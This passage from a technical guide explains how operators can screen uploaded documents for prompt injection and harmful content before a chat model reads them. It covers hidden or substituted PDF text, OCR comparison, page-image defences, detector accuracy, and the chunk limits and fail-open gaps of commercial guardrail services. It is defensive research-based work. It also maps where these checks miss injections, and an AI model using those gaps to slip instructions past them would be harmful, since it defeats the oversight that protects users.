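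Google's sample instructions need changes before a document gate can use them. They tell the judge to block conversations about politics, religion or homework, which makes sense for a shop's assistant but would also block the war report. They also tell it to answer "safe" when unsure, so files it is unsure about go through. Google advises testing the instructions on both harmless and harmful examples, and turning off Gemini's own safety filters so they do not interfere with the verdict.

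A judge is also a language model that reads untrusted text, so an injection in the document can influence its verdict. A small classifier can be fooled too, but it has no instructions to override and can only return a score. The application should clearly mark where the document begins and ends in the judge's input, accept only a fixed set of answers, and treat anything else as an incomplete check.

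The evidence on accuracy is mixed. GPT-4o and InjecGuard performed about equally well in Li and Liu's test, but GPT-4o took nearly eight seconds per text, compared with about 15 milliseconds for InjecGuard. In the CAPTURE test, GPT-4o was much more balanced than the ready-made small detectors.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a more recent comparison on web pages, found that a specialised detector with 0.8 billion parameters, BrowseSafe-Guard, beat every general model tested as a judge. The detector achieved an F1 of 98 out of 100 on raw web pages and about 93 on two simplified versions of them. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest current models, reached 84 to 87, with false alarm rates of 4% to 5%. The detector's name suggests that its training pages resembled the test pages, which would give it an advantage, so it might do much worse on contracts.

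The detectors' recall fell by 14 to 16 percentage points when they received pages as Markdown, a simple text format, even though the conversion kept every injection intact. Operators should test a detector on the output of their own extractor, because a good result on another format may not carry over.

A separate check is still useful even when the chat model is good at recognising injections. *BrowseSafe++* found that some models detected an injection when asked to look for one but followed it while carrying out a task.

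Most document gates can reasonably run a small detector on every chunk and send only the flagged chunks to a judge, along with the surrounding text. The judge can then clear the manual and recognise the handout's quotation. It can't catch an injection that the detector missed, so the detector needs high recall.

### What the file alone cannot settle

According to Google Cloud, Model Armor inspects each prompt separately and keeps no record of the conversation. This is often enough to detect injection, since a bid containing instructions for an AI reviewer is suspicious whatever the officer asks about it. Whether a document is harmful depends much more on context.

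The document's scores leave out context that the gate needs, most obviously the user's question. Someone may upload a violent tract and ask which organisation wrote it, or ask for a more persuasive version. The tract gets the same scores in both cases, but the gate should allow the first request and block the second.

A second file can also change what a document means. In a harassment case, one letter might say that the recipient will be sorry on a certain date, and a later one might say only that Friday is nearly here. The later letter looks harmless on its own. Earlier messages in the chat can also change a document's meaning. A nurse's work rota is normally harmless, but not if the user has just written that he wants to hurt her.

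Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) explains that what counts as undesirable depends heavily on context, so Mistral trained its classifier to judge the last message based on the rest of the conversation. The company offers one service for raw text and another for conversations. A screening system that sends chunks of a document to the raw-text service does not benefit from that training. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026), the current version accepts about 128,000 tokens, enough for a long contract and the discussion about it.

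The harm classifier should receive the document with the user's question and, where possible, the relevant earlier messages. The injection detector should receive only the document, because the manager's question is a genuine instruction to the model, and the detector might flag the question if it treats it as part of the contract.

The gate can still store the document's scores under the hash of the text, but its verdict also depends on the question, so it must produce a new verdict whenever the question changes. If the user first asks who wrote the tract and then asks for a stronger version of it, the gate can reuse the scores but not the verdict.

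Neither check can determine from the text alone who had the right to give instructions. The council's scoring guide might legitimately tell the AI reviewer to give extra points for local staff, but the same sentence would be an attack if a bidder put it in a bid. The application therefore has to record who wrote each file and what it is for.

Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning to reduce false alarms. That would be sensible for the scoring guide if only council staff can edit it. But the exemption should depend on who wrote the text rather than who uploaded it, since the person uploading a supplier's contract will usually be a trusted employee.

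## Checking the text the model will read

An uploaded file can yield different text depending on how it is read. The supplier's contract might show a termination fee of 9,000 euros on the page while an extractor returns 900. A safety check can therefore approve one version while the model receives another.

### One file, several readings

Software can read a file in several ways, and each can return something the others miss.

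| Reading | What it contains | How it can differ from what a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed page | Everything visible on the page | This is what the person sees |
| Text layer | The characters stored in the file | It may include invisible text, or have different characters or a different order |
| OCR output | The characters that software recognises in a picture of the page | It may contain errors, especially in small print or unfamiliar alphabets |
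| Metadata and comments | Title, author, keywords, reviewers' notes, speaker notes | Most of it does not appear on the page |
| Embedded images | Photographs, charts, screenshots, scanned pages | They are visible, but the words in them are missing from the text layer |

The gap between page and text is widest in PDFs. A PDF stores the instructions for drawing a character separately from the information that identifies it. The identifying information lets people search and copy text, and lets screen readers read it aloud. The PDF standard does not require the two to agree. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, sort the resulting disagreements into four classes:

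- **Substituted text:** the file declares different characters from the ones it draws.
- **Hidden text:** the file stores text that nobody can see on the page.
- **Changed order:** the extractor returns the visible words in a different sequence, for example by mixing up two columns.
- **Font fallback:** the file lacks some font information, so extractors have to guess the characters, and they guess differently.

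Only one of these classes involves anything invisible. A filter that looks for white or tiny text does nothing about the other three.

Liu and Ming built 25 one-page test files, each with a different cause of mismatch between the extracted text and the displayed page, and ran them through 16 programs and services that extract text from PDFs. Ten of the programs can also display pages, and each of these extracted text that differed from its own display for some of the files. The number of mismatched files ranged from 9 for Adobe Acrobat to 22 for Pdfium, an open-source library.

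Liu and Ming then built the same 25 mechanisms into more realistic documents and asked seven commercial AI services for summaries and simple facts. Depending on the service, between 12 and 21 of the mechanisms made the model report the false content at least once in ten tries. Most mechanisms that worked at all worked at least eight times. When they removed the mechanisms but left the visible pages unchanged, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content, so hallucination does not explain the earlier results.

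The planted content consisted of false claims and altered answers, not instructions. A document gate can miss this kind of content. An incorrect fee of 900 euros, for example, is neither hateful nor an instruction to the model, so a harm classifier and an injection detector would both correctly pass it, but the manager would still get a wrong summary. Catching the error requires comparing the text with the page.

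### Every reading the model receives

The gate must check every version of the document that the model receives. This is difficult if the operator sends the model the original file instead of the text that the classifier checked.

The provider's extractor may return text that the gate's extractor left out. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes hidden text that a common extraction tool did not extract but ChatGPT could read. A gate built on that tool would have given its classifier text without the injection.

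Knowing which model will read a document is not enough to know which extractor is in use. Liu and Ming found 21 working mechanisms for GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's own programming interface but 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 15 through Anthropic's interface and 19 in the web chat. Three Anthropic models of very different ability shared the same 15, which suggests that the software in front of the model mattered more than the model. The main tests date from March 2026. The counts may have changed since then, which is also a reason not to rely on a provider's extractor staying the same.

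An operator can change text extractors by accident. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many providers, uses a model's own file processing by default and a separate OCR engine if the model has none. An operator who switches models may therefore change how every PDF becomes text without changing the safety check.

Page images cause another mismatch. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the company's system turns each page into an image and gives the model both the image and the page's extracted text. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same arrangement for models that can process images. If the supplier pastes a screenshot into the contract, a gate that checks only the text layer will miss its words, but the model can read them in the page image.

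The file type can also change whether the model gets images as well as text. OpenAI extracts only text from Word files and presentations, and handles spreadsheets separately. The model therefore receives a contract's pictures if the supplier saves it as a PDF, but not if he saves it as a Word file. OpenAI also lets developers choose how detailed a PDF's page images are. A safety check that uses low-detail images can miss small print if the model receives high-detail ones.

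An operator who needs charts, signatures or page layout can create the page images in its own application, check them along with the text, and send exactly those images and that text. Otherwise, it can send the text alone. Either way, the provider never opens the original file.

If the provider has to open the file, the operator can at least find out what the provider extracts. Liu and Ming made a four-page test file that produced a different combination of outputs from each of the 16 programs and services. In a commercial product, an operator can use such a file to identify the type of processing but not the exact software, and could upload it regularly to detect changes.

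Those tests should include long files, because a product that ignores hidden text in short files may read it in long ones. In Gemini's web chat, none of the 25 mechanisms worked in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, which suggests that the product was reading page images. At 120 pages, 21 of them worked. Liu and Ming suspect that the service switches to text extraction to save money, and the user gets no sign of the change.

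### Evidence that extraction throws away

Plain text extracted from a PDF keeps the words of a hidden passage but doesn't show that they were hidden. A detector that also examines the PDF's structure could look for clues such as text colour, size and position.

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) is a large test of this idea, with 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents. A third of the files (9,774) contain a hidden instruction, and the rest are harmless. The harmless files include look-alikes, each made from the same base document and with the same software as an injected file. This makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising traces of the software.

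The researchers also kept all versions of each base document together, in either the training set or the test set, so that a detector couldn't memorise an invoice during training and then recognise its injected copy in the test. The final test used 2,919 files, 973 of them injected.

They report most results as F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

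PromptGuard, Meta's injection detector, had a recall of 0.252 on the extracted text, so it missed about three in four injected files. Its F1 was 0.390, which implies a precision of about 0.86. F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and stays low if either precision or recall is low. An ordinary average of the two would make PromptGuard look better, at 0.56.

F1 also depends on the proportion of files that are injected. A third of the test files were, so a detector that flagged every file would have a precision of one third, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5, which is a useful baseline for the results.

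| Detector | What it uses | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression | Structure | 0.502 |
| Rule-based detector | Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost | Structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid detector | Structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency model | Extracted text | 1.000, discounted |

Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did no better than flagging every file. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, did somewhat better. The hybrid detector missed only two injected files but flagged 78 harmless ones.

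The word-frequency model had a perfect score because it relied on artifacts of the generated data. The generator had wrapped each injection in a fixed marker so that the researchers could verify it was present. They found these markers and other artificial phrases among the words that the model weighted most heavily. Real injections don't have such markers, so the researchers rightly discounted the result. They removed the known markers from the text given to the hybrid detector.

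Two further checks support the hybrid detector's score. When the researchers retrained it on shuffled labels, its F1 fell to 0.500, the same as flagging everything, so the original detector had learned something from the true labels. The original also scored the injected file higher than its harmless look-alike in all 973 pairs, and with a fixed threshold it classified 95.9% of the paired files correctly.

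The comparison with PromptGuard still doesn't show how much of the improvement came from structure, because the hybrid detector had trained on files from the same generator and PromptGuard had not. A text-only detector trained on the cleaned text would have separated the effect of structure from the effect of training, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian report no score for one. Structure alone worked poorly, but the results are good evidence for combining it with text.

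The hybrid detector did worse on some hiding methods that were absent from its training data. When a message was spread across the letters of ordinary-looking text, the detector ranked the injected file above its harmless look-alike only 42.4% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When the hiding method used extremely small characters, it ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 against all the harmless test files. A document gate has the harder task of telling injected files from harmless files in general, because a real upload has no harmless look-alike to compare it with.

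The test files also limit the conclusion, because every harmless document was a single synthetic page built from one of 14 templates and filled with prepared snippets of text. A real contract may have 40 pages, several fonts, scanned signatures and comments from several law firms. Many of its oddities will be harmless, but the detector has never been run on them. The detector's false alarm rate could be much higher on real uploads, so an operator should test it on them before letting it block anything.

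### Comparing the page with the text

Murray took a more direct approach in PhantomLint, a program that looks for instructions that are present in a file's text but not visible on the page. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts the text in blocks, along with each block's position on the page.
2. It looks for passages that resemble instructions to a language model, by comparing them with a short list of typical phrases.
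3. For each block with a suspicious passage, it makes an image of that part of the page and runs OCR on it.
4. It reports the passage if the suspicious words are missing from the OCR output.

PhantomLint's method does not depend on how someone hid the text. White letters, covered letters and letters off the page all fail the same comparison. PhantomLint does not flag a training handout that openly quotes an injection, because the words are visible. To save time, it runs OCR only on suspicious areas.

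PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents Murray collected, mostly CVs and research papers. It also correctly ignored six documents whose instructions were visible. Of 3,257 papers accepted for ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, it flagged three, all wrongly, for a false alarm rate of about 0.09%. OCR had misread letters from other alphabets in two of the papers and very small print in the third.

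The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well PhantomLint works. Murray found most of the documents by searching the web for phrases known from earlier injections, and some of the same phrases are on PhantomLint's list. A politely worded injection might not resemble anything on that list. Murray reports inspecting only the flagged conference papers, so the test doesn't show whether PhantomLint missed any injections in the rest.

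The false alarm rate is more convincing, though research papers are tidier than many uploads. Faxes, stamped forms and photographs of documents would cause more OCR errors.

PhantomLint compares only passages that sound like instructions, so it would not compare the altered termination fee. It also looks for missing words rather than changes in their order. Comparing every block would cover the fee but give OCR errors many more chances to cause false alarms. An operator worried about false figures could compare all the numbers, names and dates in a contract, where a difference matters most, and allow more differences in the rest of the text.

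Murray found that OCR could read some text too faint for a person to notice, which made hidden text count as visible. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

The program took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, and 44 seconds on the other real documents, many of which were short CVs. That would be acceptable for a journal screening submissions overnight, but probably too slow for a manager waiting for a chatbot to reply.

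A faster option is to inspect the file's structure without making page images. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that looks for structures associated with their 25 mechanisms. It took less than 0.3 seconds per research paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for turning every page into an image and running OCR. It recognised all 25 mechanisms, but only on the files it was designed around.

The scanner's flags on ordinary files show why structure alone is weak evidence. The table gives the share of documents flagged in each class.

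| Class | 5,000 PDFs from the web | 4,722 research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Changed order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font fallback | 0.24% | 6.81% |

Columns and tables make the reading order ambiguous, and common typesetting software for research papers often leaves out font information. Liu and Ming examined 30 of the font flags by hand and found nothing malicious. They recommend the scanner for sorting files, not for blocking them. A gate could run the scanner on every upload and then compare the page with the text wherever the scanner finds something, although the scanner would miss new mechanisms.

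### File types, pictures and encoded text

Even a good classifier can't check content that never reaches it. Google's Model Armor shows how many gaps a document check can have. According to Google Cloud, it accepts these types:

- **PDF and plain text:** PDF, TXT and CSV.
- **Word:** DOCX, DOCM, DOTX and DOTM.
- **PowerPoint:** PPTX, PPTM, POTX, POTM and POT.
- **Excel:** XLSX, XLSM, XLTX and XLTM.

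The list leaves out the older Word format DOC, OpenDocument files, rich text and saved emails. An operator can convert these to a listed type first, provided that the gate and the model both receive the converted version, since a PDF made from an email may differ from the email itself. Several accepted types, such as DOCM and XLSM, can contain small programs called macros. Most chat tools don't need macros and can refuse those files.

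Model Armor does not screen images embedded in files. It would therefore judge a Word document containing one harmless sentence and a photographed page of threats by the sentence alone. The photograph does no harm if the chat model also receives only the text, but this becomes a serious gap if the model receives images of the pages, which include the unscreened threats.

The gate can close this gap by extracting the images, or converting whole pages to images, and submitting them separately. Model Armor accepts JPEG, PNG and BMP images within a size limit, one per request. It can screen them only in Google's "us" and "eu" multi-regions. Elsewhere, the service returns a failure, which the gate should record as an incomplete check. OCR is also useful because it lets the injection detector check the words in an image.

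Model Armor also doesn't decode encoded content, which is text that software has rewritten as other characters, usually for storage or transmission. The result looks meaningless to a person, but a capable language model can often decode it. The gate can decode common formats itself and run the same classifiers on the decoded text. Blocking every encoded string would be a worse solution, because technical logs and forwarded emails contain many harmless ones. If the gate can't decode a long string, it can leave the string out of the model's input and tell the user.

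Metadata and comments need a similar decision. The extractor can leave out metadata such as keywords, because few users who ask about a contract's terms want the model to read it. But a lawyer may upload a draft to discuss the other side's comments. In that case, the gate should extract the comments, label them as comments and check them like the rest of the text.

### Remedies and what they lose

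An operator can deal with differing readings during extraction, before any classifier runs. Each method costs something.

| Remedy | What it handles | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare page and text | Hidden and substituted text; changed order if the comparison covers it | Time, and some harmless files to OCR errors |
| Drop invisible text | Some hidden text | The text of searchable scans and descriptions for blind readers |
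| Rebuild the text with OCR | Anything in the text layer that differs from the page | Accuracy, links, image descriptions and time |
| Send page images only | The same, and the model follows visible injections less often | Accuracy on some tasks |

Filters that drop invisible text can miss many kinds of it. OpenDataLoader, an extractor with built-in filters for hidden text, removed 3 of the 11 kinds in Liu and Ming's test. It missed the others because its filters detected only particular ways of hiding text. The filters were also not designed for substituted text.

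This remedy also removes text that belongs in the file. Many scanners produce a picture of each page and lay invisible OCR text over it to make the document searchable. If the manager uploads a scanned lease and the gate drops all invisible text, the model receives an empty document. Accessible files also contain hidden descriptions of images for people who use screen readers, and sometimes replacement text for symbols that the software would otherwise misread.

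The gate can separate most of these cases by comparing invisible text with the part of the page it covers. In a scanned lease, the hidden words should match the visible ones apart from a few OCR errors, so they can stay. An invisible paragraph that matches nothing on the page is suspicious. Image descriptions won't match any visible words either, but the file normally labels them as descriptions. The extractor can keep that label and send the descriptions through the injection detector, since anyone can write an instruction in them too.

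Rebuilding the text from page images with OCR makes these distinctions unnecessary, because OCR finds only what is on the page. This method suits scans, whose text layer came from OCR anyway, and files that have failed a comparison. In an ordinary contract, it replaces exact characters with guesses, and a misread digit in a fee could do as much damage as one that someone changed deliberately.

OCR also doesn't remove an injection printed openly on the page. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, documents with planted instructions to change the form of its answer. The model followed 71% of these instructions when it received the original text, 42% when it received an OCR transcript, and only 1% when it received the page as an image. The transcript therefore still needs an injection detector, even though it contains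 only visible words.

Because the figure for images is low, one possible defence is to send the model pictures of the pages instead of text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested this on ten models in *Render Before Reading* (2026). They suspect it works because developers train models to follow instructions mainly in text. On a set of uploaded documents, the success rate of injections fell from 75% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 98% to 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When attackers could adapt their wording to the defence, the rate for GPT-5.4 mini rose to 18%, compared with the 100% they achieved with text.

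Liu and colleagues found similar variation among six models. When Qwen read an image, it rarely added a planted line to its answer, but it followed the planted instruction 78% of the time when told to replace the whole answer. An operator who tested only one kind of instruction could badly misjudge the protection. The researchers also gave the attacker several attempts per document. After eight attempts, two of the three models in that test had lost most of the protection, at least against the milder instructions.

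Images can also make answers worse. On ordinary questions, all six models kept at least 93% of the answer quality they had with text. When a question required two separate passages, Qwen kept only 62% and GPT-5-nano 89%, while the other four lost little or nothing. Managers often ask such questions, for example when they compare a fee on page six with an exception on page thirty. On programming tasks, which depend on exact characters, Zhang and colleagues saw a drop of 9 to 10 percentage points for two of three models.

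The protection could also disappear with a model update. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model further on harmless instructions presented as images, it became more likely to follow instructions in images generally. Providers have good commercial reasons to train models this way, since users want to photograph a form and have the model follow its instructions. An operator who relies on page images should repeat the injection tests whenever the provider changes the model.

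## Long files and files that cannot be checked

A supply contract with all its annexes can run to 200 pages, or about 600,000 characters. Several chat models accept a million tokens in one request, so they can take the whole file and still have room for the conversation. Most classifiers can't take the whole file, so the gate has to split the text for them. The gate also needs a rule for files that no classifier could check.

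### How much text a check accepts

Model Armor's filters for prompt injection, harmful content and child sexual abuse material each accept up to 65,536 tokens, according to Google Cloud. That is about 262,000 characters of English, or about 87 pages of 3,000 characters each. The filter for sensitive data, such as card numbers, accepts about 130,000 tokens. Model Armor skips any file larger than 4 MB.

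An operator has to watch both the token limit and the file size, because they affect different files. A plain-text file of 600,000 characters is only about 0.6 MB but contains about 150,000 tokens, more than twice what the injection filter accepts. A 20-page colour scan can exceed 4 MB while containing only a few thousand words.

If a filter finds a match in a text over its token limit, it reports the match as usual. If it finds nothing, it returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED instead of NO_MATCH_FOUND, and the gate should record the check as incomplete. A program that blocks on a match and allows everything else would treat such a text as clean. A harmless text of 100,000 tokens is within the sensitive-data filter's limit but over the injection filter's, so the first filter returns NO_MATCH_FOUND and the second returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED.

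In one case, Model Armor can return EXECUTION_SKIPPED even though a filter found a match. Operators can write exclusion rules, which exempt chosen words or patterns from a filter, but Model Armor applies them only to the first 130,000 tokens. If a longer text produces a match that no rule covers in that first part, Model Armor cannot confirm whether a rule would have exempted it, so it returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED with a message giving the reason.

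Google has raised these limits quickly. In June 2025, Google Cloud listed limits of 2,000 tokens for the injection filter and 10,000 for the harm filters, and warned that longer texts would make detection less accurate without producing an error. By August 2026, it listed 10,000 tokens for all of them, and the filters returned EXECUTION_SKIPPED for over-long texts with no match. The 65,536 figure comes from the November 2026 documentation. A 40-page contract, at about 30,000 tokens, exceeded both earlier limits but fits now. Code written in 2025 may handle only yes or no results and so mishandle a skipped check. Operators should test for this by sending an over-long file through the gate after every update.

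Microsoft's Prompt Shields accepts much less. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, a page from about 2024, lists a limit of 10,000 characters for the user's prompt and 10,000 in total for up to five documents. Ten thousand characters is little more than three pages. The limit still seems to apply, because two current gateways are built around it. TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield* lists a limit of 10,000 characters per request, and API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* says the company's AISIX gateway never sends more than that in one call. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, a longer input produces an error, which a developer is less likely to overlook than a skipped check.

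That limit applies to direct calls to the service. Microsoft gives no character limit for the version built into its Foundry platform, but warns that an option called Spotlighting can push large documents over the input limits. Spotlighting re-encodes a document so that the model treats it as less trustworthy, and the encoded text uses more tokens.

The best figure for the size limit on Amazon's stand-alone check comes from a weaker source, a change to LiteLLM that the developer giulio-leone proposed in *feat(guardrails): chunk large Bedrock guardrail requests to avoid 429*. According to the proposal, Amazon's service accepts only 25,000 characters per call and returns error 429 for longer texts. That error normally means that a program has sent too many requests. A gateway that responds by waiting and trying again will get the same error every time, because the text is still too long.

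The table shows the minimum number of calls for the 600,000-character contract, without any overlap between chunks.

| Check | Limit per call | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Moderation 2 | About 128,000 tokens | 2 |
| Model Armor, injection and harm filters | 65,536 tokens | 3 |
| Bedrock Guardrails, stand-alone check | 25,000 characters | 24 |
| Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters | 60 |

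The token figures are for English. In many other languages a token covers fewer characters, so the gate should count tokens instead of estimating them from the length of the text.

### False alarms in long files

Gates often let neighbouring chunks overlap, so that a sentence cut in two at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next. For a text of length L, chunks of length c and an overlap of v characters:

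number of chunks = 1 + (L − c) ÷ (c − v), rounded up

With 600,000 characters, chunks of 10,000 and an overlap of 500, that makes 1 + 590,000 ÷ 9,500, or 64 chunks.

Under the rule that one flagged chunk flags the whole file, if the classifier wrongly flags a share p of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, then for a harmless file of n chunks:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Overlap (characters) | Chunks | Harmless files flagged if p is 0.1% | Harmless files flagged if p is 1% |
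|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 500 | 64 | 6.2% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 75 | 7.2% | 53% |
| 5,000 | 119 | 11% | 70% |

A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks would stop nearly half of all harmless contracts of this length. If 10 out of 1,000 such contracts were bad and the classifier caught all 10, it would also flag about 470 harmless ones. To keep false alarms at 2% of files, it could wrongly flag only about one chunk in 3,200.

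Real errors are not independent. A machine manual full of commands may trigger the detector on 20 pages, while a lease triggers it on none. When errors cluster like this, the same number of flagged chunks falls on fewer files than the table suggests. With a rate of 1% per chunk, the share of files flagged could be anywhere from 1%, if errors always came together, to the 47% in the table. An operator can't work out the actual share from a vendor's rate for short texts and can only find it by running whole files of realistic length through the gate.

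More chunks also give the gate more chances to catch a bad file, but only if the bad material is spread across many of them. If a classifier catches half of all hateful chunks and its errors are independent, the gate will almost certainly flag a tract that has ten of them. But a single hidden sentence in a 200-page contract appears in only one chunk, or two if it falls in an overlap. The other 62 or 63 chunks add false alarms without helping to catch it.

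The two checks can therefore use different rules for long files. The gate might require the harm classifier to flag two chunks that are not neighbours, since neighbouring chunks share text and one phrase could trigger both. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per chunk, requiring any two flags would reduce false alarms on the 64-chunk file from 47% to about 13%. This rule would miss a file with one short hateful passage, which an operator might accept in a long historical source. It would be a poor rule for injections, since one sentence can be enough to steer the model.

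For injections, having a judge model review the flagged chunks works better than a stricter rule. If the check wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, a harmless contract of 64 chunks produces fewer than one flagged chunk on average, so the judge has little to read. If the judge cleared nine in ten of these false alarms, the share of harmless files of this length that are flagged would fall from 47% to about 6%. Operators would have to test on their own documents whether a judge can do that.

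### What splitting loses

A classifier that receives only one chunk cannot use context from the others, which can cause both false alarms and misses. A training handout may explain on one page that the next page quotes a prompt injection. If the split falls between those pages, the detector receives the quotation without the explanation and may flag it. A harassment file may contain a series of notes that are threatening only when read together, and a harm classifier that scores them separately may miss the threat.

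Overlap keeps a passage whole in at least one chunk if the passage is no longer than the overlap. An overlap of 500 characters, or about 80 words, is enough for any sentence of ordinary length. It does not help with two related passages 30 pages apart. Increasing the overlap also soon becomes expensive, since going from 500 to 5,000 characters nearly doubles the number of calls in the example.

Choosing better places to split the text uses fewer resources. The TrueFoundry gateway limits chunks to 9,500 characters, leaving a margin because it and Azure count characters differently. It tries to split at a paragraph break first, then at a line break, the end of a sentence, or a space between words, and it splits a word only if it has to. A chunk may be only half full if that gives a better break, so the contract could produce from 64 to about 127 chunks. TrueFoundry uses no overlap, so an instruction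 that continues into a second paragraph can still be split between two chunks. A gate that splits at paragraph breaks and also repeats the last few sentences would avoid most such cases.

To find meaning that depends on distant passages, the gate needs a second pass that reads more text at once. After a small detector has read the contract in 64 chunks, Model Armor could reread it in three, or a general model could read it in full, together with the user's question. The application could also give the general model all the chunks with borderline scores in one input, which would bring together the scattered notes in the harassment file.

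The wide pass should not replace the narrow one, because a single sentence may affect the score of an 80-page text less than that of a three-page chunk. An operator can measure this by putting the same test passage at the beginning, middle and end of files of different lengths and comparing how often each pass finds it.

A gate can stop checking a file at the first flag or continue to the end. TrueFoundry sends no further chunks once it has found an attack, which saves calls if the gate is going to block the file anyway. But a gate that removes the flagged passage and passes on the rest must check every chunk, because the file may contain another attack.

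### Checking only part of a file

Some gates truncate a long text and check only the beginning. If the gate checks only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, it covers less than 2% of the text. Model Armor's full limit would cover only 44%. The unchecked part starts at the same point in every file and always includes the annexes, where hidden text might attract the least attention.

Truncation is acceptable if the model receives only the part that the gate has checked, but the system must tell the manager where the text stops. Otherwise she might ask about the termination fee, which is on page 160, and conclude from the answer that the contract has none.

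Checking a random sample of chunks leaves unchecked text scattered throughout the file. A gate that checks 16 of 64 chunks will almost always detect a document that is hateful throughout, but it has only about a 25% chance of picking the one chunk that contains a hidden instruction. Sampling is useful for estimating how much harmful material a file library contains, but it is a weak defence against injections.

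Ready-made services can also leave part of a text unchecked. According to Google Cloud, Model Armor's filter for malicious links scans only the first 256 web addresses in a text. A thesis with a long bibliography could exceed that limit, so the application should count the links and submit any beyond the first 256 separately.

Microsoft says the default harm filters and the optional Prompt Shields in its Foundry platform apply to the latest user content. If an application splits a long contract into several user messages and sends them together, these filters may therefore check only the last part.

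### Checks that never run

A file may also go unchecked because the gate has nothing to submit, the service rejects the file or the service is down. LiteLLM documents most of these cases for its connection to Model Armor. By default, it blocks the request if a document is too large, has data that cannot be decoded or is sent by reference, or if Model Armor returns an error.

Two settings loosen this blocking. The narrower one, "skip_unscannable_attachments", lets through files sent by reference but still blocks requests when a document is too large or Model Armor fails. If an operator sets the broader one, "fail_on_error", to false, LiteLLM lets files through unchecked in all three cases. Its name suggests a setting for service outages, so an operator could turn it off to keep requests going through during an outage and accidentally admit every document over 4 MB as well.

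The strict default does not cover images and other file types that Model Armor's document check does not support. These pass through LiteLLM unchecked, regardless of the two settings. If the model can read images, the operator has to block them or check them separately. LiteLLM's list of blocked cases also omits documents that are under 4 MB but over the token limit, such as the plain-text contract, so an operator should test what the gateway does when Model Armor returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED.

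Other products have different defaults:

| Why the file goes unchecked | Where | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| The request contains only a reference to the file | LiteLLM with Model Armor | Request blocked |
| The document is over 4 MB | LiteLLM with Model Armor | Request blocked |
| The file type is unsupported, such as an image | LiteLLM with Model Armor | File passes unchecked |
| Azure's service fails or times out | API7's AISIX gateway | Request blocked |
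| Model Armor is unavailable | Google's built-in check for Gemini models | Request can continue unchecked |
| The check handles only text | Google's built-in check for Gemini models | Document not screened |
| The gateway does not forward PDFs | Bifrost with Bedrock Guardrails | Document not screened |

The built-in check for Gemini models on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform does not screen documents, so a developer who attaches a PDF to a request there must send it to Model Armor separately. The similarly named Gemini Enterprise has an integration that does screen documents.

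The same integration can continue without a check when Model Armor is unavailable or has certain internal errors. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide to a tool for testing AI applications, reports that Google documents this behaviour. A normal answer from the model therefore does not prove that the check ran. Promptfoo recommends turning on Google's logging and counting skipped and failed checks separately from clean ones. For its own service, Microsoft advises developers to confirm that the content filter's result contains no error object.

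Bifrost's *AWS Bedrock* is unusually clear that the gateway does not send files or PDF attachments to Amazon's guardrails. It sends text and, if the operator enables it, images.

Incomplete checks, like false alarms, are more likely in long files because each chunk adds another chance of one. If one call in 1,000 fails and the failures are independent, a 64-chunk file has a 6.2% chance of at least one missing result. TrueFoundry retries a call up to twice when Azure reports that it is overloaded or temporarily unavailable, but does not retry after a timeout or network error. If one chunk contains an attack and another returns an error, TrueFoundry rightly gives the attack priority and blocks the request. A gate should keep the results for the chunks that succeeded, so that a later attempt needs to check only the missing ones.

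Many of these failures come from quotas. Model Armor allows 1,200 calls a minute per project by default. In Google Cloud's example, 500 users a minute need 1,000 calls, one for each prompt and one for each answer. If every user also uploaded a contract that took three calls, they would need 2,500. AWS's *Quotas* lists a limit of 1,500 calls a minute for Amazon's newer check and warns that the service may refuse a sudden burst even below that limit. At 64 calls per contract, the limit allows about 23 contracts a minute. An operator who plans capacity by counting users will therefore run out of calls when a team uploads a folder of contracts.

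### Attached documents in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's documentation does not make clear whether Bedrock Guardrails checks a document attached to a chat request. AWS's *ContentBlock* lists documents among the things a message can contain, and says the guardrail assesses the entire message unless the developer marks particular parts for checking. Read literally, this includes attachments.

The more detailed pages suggest instead that guardrails do not check documents. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* lists the fields that a guardrail evaluates when developers send chat requests through the Converse interface. The list includes text but not documents. According to AWS's *GuardrailConverseContentBlock*, developers can mark only text and images for checking, the same two types that the stand-alone check accepts. The newer check accepts only text. AWS's *Concepts* mentions documents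 only as a type that its message format could carry in the future.

An operator should assume that the guardrail does not read attachments, and submit the extracted text as text input. This is especially important if the developer marks any part of the conversation for checking, because the guardrail then skips everything unmarked, as it does with tags, and documents can't be marked. The guardrail also doesn't check tool results, so a contract that the assistant fetches from a shared drive needs a separate check.

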